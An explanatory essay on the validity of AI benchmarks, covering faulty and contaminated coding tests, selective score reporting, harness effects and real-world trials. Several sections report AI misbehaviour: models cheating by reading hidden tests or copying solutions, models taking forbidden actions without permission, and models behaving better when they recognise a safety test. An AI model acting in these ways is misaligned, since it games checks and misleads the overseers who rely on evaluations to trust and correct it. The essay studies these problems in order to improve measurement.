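
The strongest single dimension in these scores accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, counting one unit per benchmark. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first held 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true drop could have been zero. Release date also partly reflects real ability, because newer models are generally better.

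Before the analysis, Zhu set two tests of whether economic benchmarks measure something other benchmarks don't, and their results differed. The structural test keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than expected in random data. The second factor accounted for 0.91 units of variance, well short of the required 1.57. Only one factor passed, both before and after adjusting for date, so the economic benchmarks had no separate factor on this test.

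The predictive test leaves out one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but too consistent to be chance under the linear methods that predicted best. The plain average predicted better than the three factors under methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate.

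These findings are compatible, because a pattern can be too weak to count as a factor in 96 entries and still help a little with prediction. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks at least as much as predictions of the economic ones, so the result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. But it is a reason to publish separate scores on leaderboards along with the average. Zhu also advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, so that the general trend doesn't dominate the comparison.

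### Empty labels or a real general ability?

A sceptic could argue that capability benchmarks don't measure the separate abilities they name. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores rank models in the same order, the second score adds almost no information to the first, and both may only show which models are larger or newer. Someone who sees a model improve on ten benchmarks may then mistake a single improvement for ten separate ones.

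The other reading is that the models have a general ability. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists have debated what that pattern means for more than a century without concluding that vocabulary and arithmetic are the same skill. The link with size is also compatible with this reading. Children get taller as they get older, but a ruler still measures their height. If training a larger model makes it better at many things, a general factor should grow with size.

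Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. If every developer improves reasoning and knowledge together, even perfect tests of the two would rank the models in nearly the same order. A sample that included models trained heavily on mathematics and little else might separate the labels clearly. Desai and colleagues therefore show that the labels are hard to tell apart among the models they tested, but they do not show that the reasoning questions can be answered without reasoning.

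To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to change one ability without changing the others. For example, they could train a model on many more facts but no more problems and see whether only its knowledge scores rise. Kearns suggests interfering with the parts of a model's network that seem to support a particular capability. Such experiments would also come closer to Borsboom's standard, because they test what causes a score. For now, a clear lead on a reasoning benchmark is decent evidence that a model is stronger overall, but weak evidence that it is better at reasoning specifically.

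## What can raise a benchmark score without raising the ability?

A lead on a benchmark is evidence of a stronger model only if it comes from the model's ability. It may instead come from answers in the training data, a lucky result that the developer chose to publish, better software around the model, or a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, had some of these problems, as well as faults that lowered scores.

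### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds its tasks from resolved fault reports and change requests in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A model receives the text of a report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the change, while the second passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change broke nothing else. A model solves a task only if its code passes every test, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

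The programmers who made the original fix wrote the tests to check that fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark therefore underrated models. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024 it released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the review had probably removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

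Developers soon quoted the score whenever they released a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed together. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had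 stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are likely to be more common among those because they can make a model fail. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not review the other 362. But if 59.4% of all the tasks were nearly impossible, only 203 would be left, and the best model had solved about twice that many, 404. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, gave an earlier estimate of 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

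Faults like these hide ability. If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A best score of 80.9% would then be close to the ceiling, and slow gains in the score would be poor evidence of whether models were still improving.

### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Both percentages assume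 that the 445 tasks the filter did not flag were sound.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, and this time named no replacement (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

The faults in SWE-bench Pro could raise or lower scores. Some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Lax tests can explain some of these passes, and models may also have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it.

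### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is particularly exposed to it because the benchmark consists of public code, which developers also use to train their models. OpenAI warned about this when it released SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI later found signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not mention. The model's written reasoning referred to that setting and to the later version of the software that introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses, though.

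OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result.

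Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan tried to measure the effect of contamination on two older programming benchmarks. They compared performance on the test problems most similar to a model's training data with performance on those least similar, and found gaps of 32–62.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because problems that often appear online may also be easier.

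Contamination matters more when the tests are faulty. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that the task description omits. Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI did not find faulty and fail the faulty ones, so both score about 75%. If one had also memorized the answers to 31 of the faulty tasks, its score would rise to about 81%, although it would be no better at programming.

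The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. Outsiders cannot check the audit task by task because OpenAI did not publish its labels. But OpenAI reported contamination in its own model and later rejected the replacement it had recommended. Developers have also continued to publish scores they know are doubtful. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a footnote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

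### Publishing the best of many results

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of providers could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that one provider had tested 27 versions.

Reporting only the best score from several versions favours luck as well as merit, as when a candidate sits an exam repeatedly and reports the best mark. On average, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors above its true level. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives one score a margin of ±27 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and luck would add roughly 28. The gain would be smaller with more votes for each version.

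LMArena rejects the charge of unfairness. It says that any provider may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. According to The Decoder, it also argues that private testing is good if it helps models match what millions of people prefer. This is a fair point when the versions really differ, but readers still need to know how many versions the provider tried.

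Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires providers to confirm in writing that the version they tested is identical to the one they will release. The rule addresses a complaint from 2025, when critics accused Meta of publishing results for its Llama 4 model that came from an internal version. A provider could follow the rule and still test several versions, then release the one with the luckiest score.

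Developers can also select among settings in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that re-running tests under different conditions to get higher scores can serve a company's marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's documentation for an internal test of false statements didn't even give the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation for late changes to scores, saying that the model version, settings and grading may all still be changing in the last hours before a launch.

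### The software around the model

A model takes a benchmark through a harness, which consists of the software, prompts and tools around it. In a programming test, for instance, the harness determines whether the model can search the files and how much of its earlier work it can still see. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the largest influence that an evaluator has on scores in tests of agents. Results for the same model can differ widely:

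| Benchmark | Model | What changed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench | GPT-4 | Harness | 2.7% to 28.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | Harness | Up to 11 points apart |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Harness | Up to 15 points apart |
| GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice science questions | gpt-oss | Prompt and sampling settings | 74% to 80%, which could be chance |
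| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two memory settings | 13.3% and 38.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra | Harness, with the best effort setting for each | 62.7% and 99.9% |

Scores can also depend on the company that hosts a model. Epoch AI tested the same open models on the GPQA questions through various hosts and counted technical errors as wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% through some hosts and less than 40% through others. Some hosts cut off its answers or rejected requests when too many arrived, so the low scores reflected problems with the host more than the model's knowledge of science.

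ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and goal of each game, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with human players. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, runs every model through the same minimal harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's unexpectedly low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of moves grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest ones. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games nearly tripled.

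*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release the model, reports two scores. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, a gain of about 37 points. Effort settings made much less difference. With the second harness, the model scored 96.7% at the lowest setting and averaged 98.3% across all six, so the best setting was only 1.6 points above the average.

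Which score is right depends on the competence in question. ARC Prize thinks that an AI with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down and remember. The standard harness tests this and also gives the fairest comparison between companies. OpenAI points out that its customers use the model with the memory features on, so a buyer may learn more from the higher score. The 37 points therefore measure a real competence of the model and harness together.

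Many outlets wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mistake, which TNW had also made in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, says a model is cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model obtained information about hidden tests in one task and about the expected answer in another. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

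METR measures a model's "time horizon" with more than 100 software tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It estimates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it had caught the model cheating:

| Detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
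|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The usual rule may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. All three treatments depend on METR noticing the cheating, because an undetected case counts as an ordinary success.

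METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often the model cheats.

Some models have also raised their scores on programming benchmarks by copying solutions. IQuest-Coder appeared to beat much larger models on SWE-bench until a developer noticed that it had copied solutions from later versions of the code, which were in the test environment. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied answers in the same way. An evaluator who sees only the final score cannot tell whether a model copied its solutions.

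### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers have measured it by showing a model records of conversations and asking which ones come from tests, and by counting how often the model remarks on being tested while it works. They have also made the model more or less likely to believe it is being tested, to see whether its behaviour changes.

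Needham and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test example as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows how well a model can recognize a test when asked, but not whether it considers the question on its own.

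Developers look for spontaneous remarks by a model that it might be in a test, and often report them in a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety test. This count misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore also suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of a test, and misbehaviour sometimes increased.

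A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), also found that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. After the study's training method was applied, OpenAI's o3 model secretly took forbidden actions in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this belief, it misbehaved less if it suspected a test. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model spotting tests.

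In 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. But percentages from different studies are hard to compare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) ask that claims about evaluation awareness include the conditions, the number of cases behind a percentage and the scoring method.

Evaluation awareness weakens safety results more than capability results. A model that cannot solve a mathematics problem still cannot solve it after realising it is a test. It could do badly on purpose, which would matter if the test were meant to detect a dangerous ability, but a high score would still be evidence of ability. A model that is able to misbehave, however, can usually also refrain, so it may behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of safety tests and behaves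 perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 1%, but the rate in ordinary use will be 5% if the model never suspects a test there.

A perfect safety score is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would act on targets without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra may behave better, but it may also be better at recognising this kind of test, and we can't tell which from the two percentages. METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had evidently been able to detect it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

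### Can the ranking survive?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on benchmarks, accepts that they have serious flaws. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has also studied why they drove progress anyway, and part of his answer is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are too high.

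Researchers compared image-recognition models for years on the same test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, so the models might have become fitted to those photographs. The best-known test of this is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original procedure closely. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, by a slightly larger margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse had not caused the drop and that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

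A ranking stays correct when inflation raises every model's score by about the same amount. Suppose two models deserve 70 and 65 points. If both gain 12 points from familiar questions, they score 82 and 77, and the better model still leads. If the better one gains only 2 while the other gains 12, they score 72 and 77, and the order is wrong. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested a remedy based on this idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). They gave 61 language models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. This is like sending every candidate in the welding example on the two-week course.

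The evidence from programming benchmarks is mixed. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the four models that led on SWE-bench Verified also led on the new benchmark, with much lower scores. This would be expected if Hardt's argument is right, though Scale AI made the new benchmark and it later proved faulty. But the order changed when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

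The image models of 2019 were also easier to compare because they all did the same task on a photograph, without a harness or any chance to search for the answer. Language models differ in how much of a benchmark they have seen and how often they exploit a scorer, so it is less safe to assume that their scores are equally inflated. Rankings are also less reliable when the best models have similar scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the leading models well. Even on 500 tasks, a lead of a point or two may be luck, whether or not any model has seen the answers.

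Hardt's defence is therefore most useful for choosing between models that differ clearly and have had similar preparation, and less useful for finding out whether a model has reached a particular level of ability. OpenAI uses evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and for that purpose it matters whether the model can handle 11 hours of work or 270, even if it outranks every rival.

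## Do benchmark scores predict performance outside the test?

Even if a benchmark has no leaked answers, faulty tests or exploitable bugs, its score describes only what a model did in the test, while a buyer wants to know what it will do in a clinic, a software project or an office. Several studies published in 2026 compared the two. In most of them, results outside the test were much worse than the scores suggested, though often for reasons other than the model's ability. The main exception is computer security, where the abilities that models showed in tests also worked against real systems.

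### When a model sits an exam written for people

An exam tests a few skills and relies on their association with others. The written questions in a medical licensing exam cover drugs and diseases, and hardly test whether a candidate can get a nervous patient to mention the symptom that matters. Doctors learn to do that on hospital wards, so the exam can leave it out and still predict how well they perform. A language model learned the answers from text, so a high score is weak evidence that it has the other skills.

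Psychologists call the condition for comparing two populations on one test measurement invariance. A test meets it if two test-takers with the same level of the property have the same chance of getting each score, whichever population they belong to. For a score X, a property θ and a population G,

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ).

Suppose clinical competence is the average of medical knowledge and interviewing skill, each marked out of 100, and an exam measures only knowledge. A typical doctor is about equally good at both, so a doctor with a competence of 65 scores about 65 on the exam. A model with 95 for knowledge and 35 for interviewing also has a competence of 65, but it scores 95 on the exam. If a clinic interpreted that score as it would a doctor's, it would overestimate the model's competence by 30 points.

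The same exam could still be invariant as a measure of medical knowledge, since the model does have 95 for knowledge. Whether the exam is invariant therefore depends on which property people take the score to measure. Researchers can detect some violations of invariance from the test results by checking whether the same questions are hard for people and models with equal total marks. But this check cannot reveal that a model lacks a skill that no question tests, so someone also has to observe the model at work.

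### Three reasons for a gap

When a model's results at work are worse than its test score suggested, the model may be too weak to do the whole task, even without a person involved. People may also use a capable model badly, by leaving out facts it needs or ignoring its good advice. Or the model and its user may both do well, but the extra work they produce piles up at a later stage, for instance because nobody has time to review it.

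These problems need different remedies, since a stronger model might fix the first but worsen the last by producing more work to review. Researchers can tell the causes apart by comparing the model alone on the full task, a person with the model, and the organisation's final output. Few studies make more than one of these comparisons. Weak ability is also hard to separate from poor use, because a model that asked better questions would need less from its user.

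### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

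Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had a language model to consult. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was about as well as the control group did.

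The conversations show where the correct answers went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because people told them too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Written scenarios avoid this problem because a doctor has already picked out the relevant facts.

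The drop from about 70% to under 34.5% happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

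Scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did.

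The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old. Newer models may interview people better, but a higher exam score would not show that. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

### Doctors who use a model

In an earlier study cited by Bean and colleagues, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone, even though doctors know which symptoms matter. A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each, without telling them beforehand that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. A doctor may therefore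 do better on average with a model and still get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. This has raised concern that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work. But a written test does not measure manual skill or whether a beginner knows what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of the question, which compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet on a series of tasks in a real laboratory.

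About 5% of the group with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without them. So few people finished in either group that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. A later analysis pooled the individual tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

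The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 than it is for no effect. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so a regulator who needs to know what current models add has to extrapolate from results for older models or rely on written tests.

### Code that passes the tests

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code through a pull request, which someone else reviews. In an open-source project, the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests in place of their judgement. OpenAI found faulty tests and leaked answers in the benchmark, but even when the tests are sound, a change can pass them that no maintainer would accept.

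For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 of the original human changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had merged all 47 human changes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the maximum, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

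Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions.

The maintainers are inconsistent, which limits the precision of any such comparison. Dividing by 68% also assumes that arbitrary rejections affect good human work and good AI work equally. METR also tried a softer standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were again about half the test result.

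METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises code after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found weak signs that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and became statistically insignificant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release.

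Some newer benchmarks try to score what maintainers care about. FrontierCode 2.0, listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page, grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. It has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects.

### Research without a right answer

A poor result is easier to attribute to the model when no user is involved and nobody later in the process slows the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model faces data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results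 as they would a conference submission.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Engineering benchmarks had correctly suggested that the agents could do this part of the work.

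The agents failed at deciding what the evidence meant and what to try next. They began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. Both spent less than half their model-use budget. An AI reviewer repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough, for many of the same reasons the human experts later gave, but the agents mostly added caveats when they should have changed the method. A benchmark with an automatic scorer can easily miss this weakness, because its makers have already chosen the goal and decided what counts as success.

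Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the first model's software was probably not the main cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models too. Their findings also don't show how much AI research needs this kind of judgement. Some of it consists of improving a known score, which agents already do well.

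### Nearly finished office work

A benchmark score that gives credit for partial success can be much higher than one that counts only complete success. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. An agent has to find facts in many emails, messages and documents, some of them contradictory, and then produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. Graders check each result against a list of requirements.

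At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of these checks, but it passed every check on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference between partial and complete success. If a task has n checks and a model passes each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all is pⁿ. With 20 checks, that chance is 12% when p is 0.90, 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99. Real checks are not independent, since a model that misses an important file may fail several at once. But when the partial score is already high, a small rise in it can still bring a large rise in the rate of complete success, so a low rate today is a poor guide to the rate a year later.

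The figure a buyer needs depends on how the work will be used. Someone who will correct a draft anyway can benefit from a model that gets most of it right. A firm that wants to send the work straight to a client needs to know how often it is completely right, or at least how often it contains errors that would matter to the client.

Artificial Analysis ranks models on this benchmark mainly by a rating that combines the checks with direct comparisons between models' work. On version 1.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) has 1,811 points and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has 1,653. The newer model is clearly better at these tasks, but the ratings do not show how often either finishes a task without an error.

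### More code, but not much more software

A model that does its own part well may still add little if the rest of the work cannot keep up. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months with the help of AI. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

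By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods, which average over the whole period since each developer started, gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

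A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. They don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. He et al. point out that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

Reviewers could not keep up with the additional code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that share would not include changes with faults that nobody had noticed yet. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without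 an explicit review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from lines of code to released software. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. A commit is a recorded set of changes to the code, and a release is a version that the developers publish for others to use. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended, output changed as follows:

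| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If U is the code that arrives at a stage and H is the human effort there, both set to 1 before AI, a simple version with equal weights is

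output = (½U⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 matches their estimate of how poorly code substitutes for human effort (an elasticity of 0.25), while the equal weights are a simplifying assumption. If H stays the same, doubling U raises output by only 21%, and no increase in U can raise it by more than 26%. A benchmark for writing code could therefore measure the growth in U perfectly and still poorly predict how much more software people will get.

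Releases are not necessarily useful either. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study also does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

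### When the tests were right

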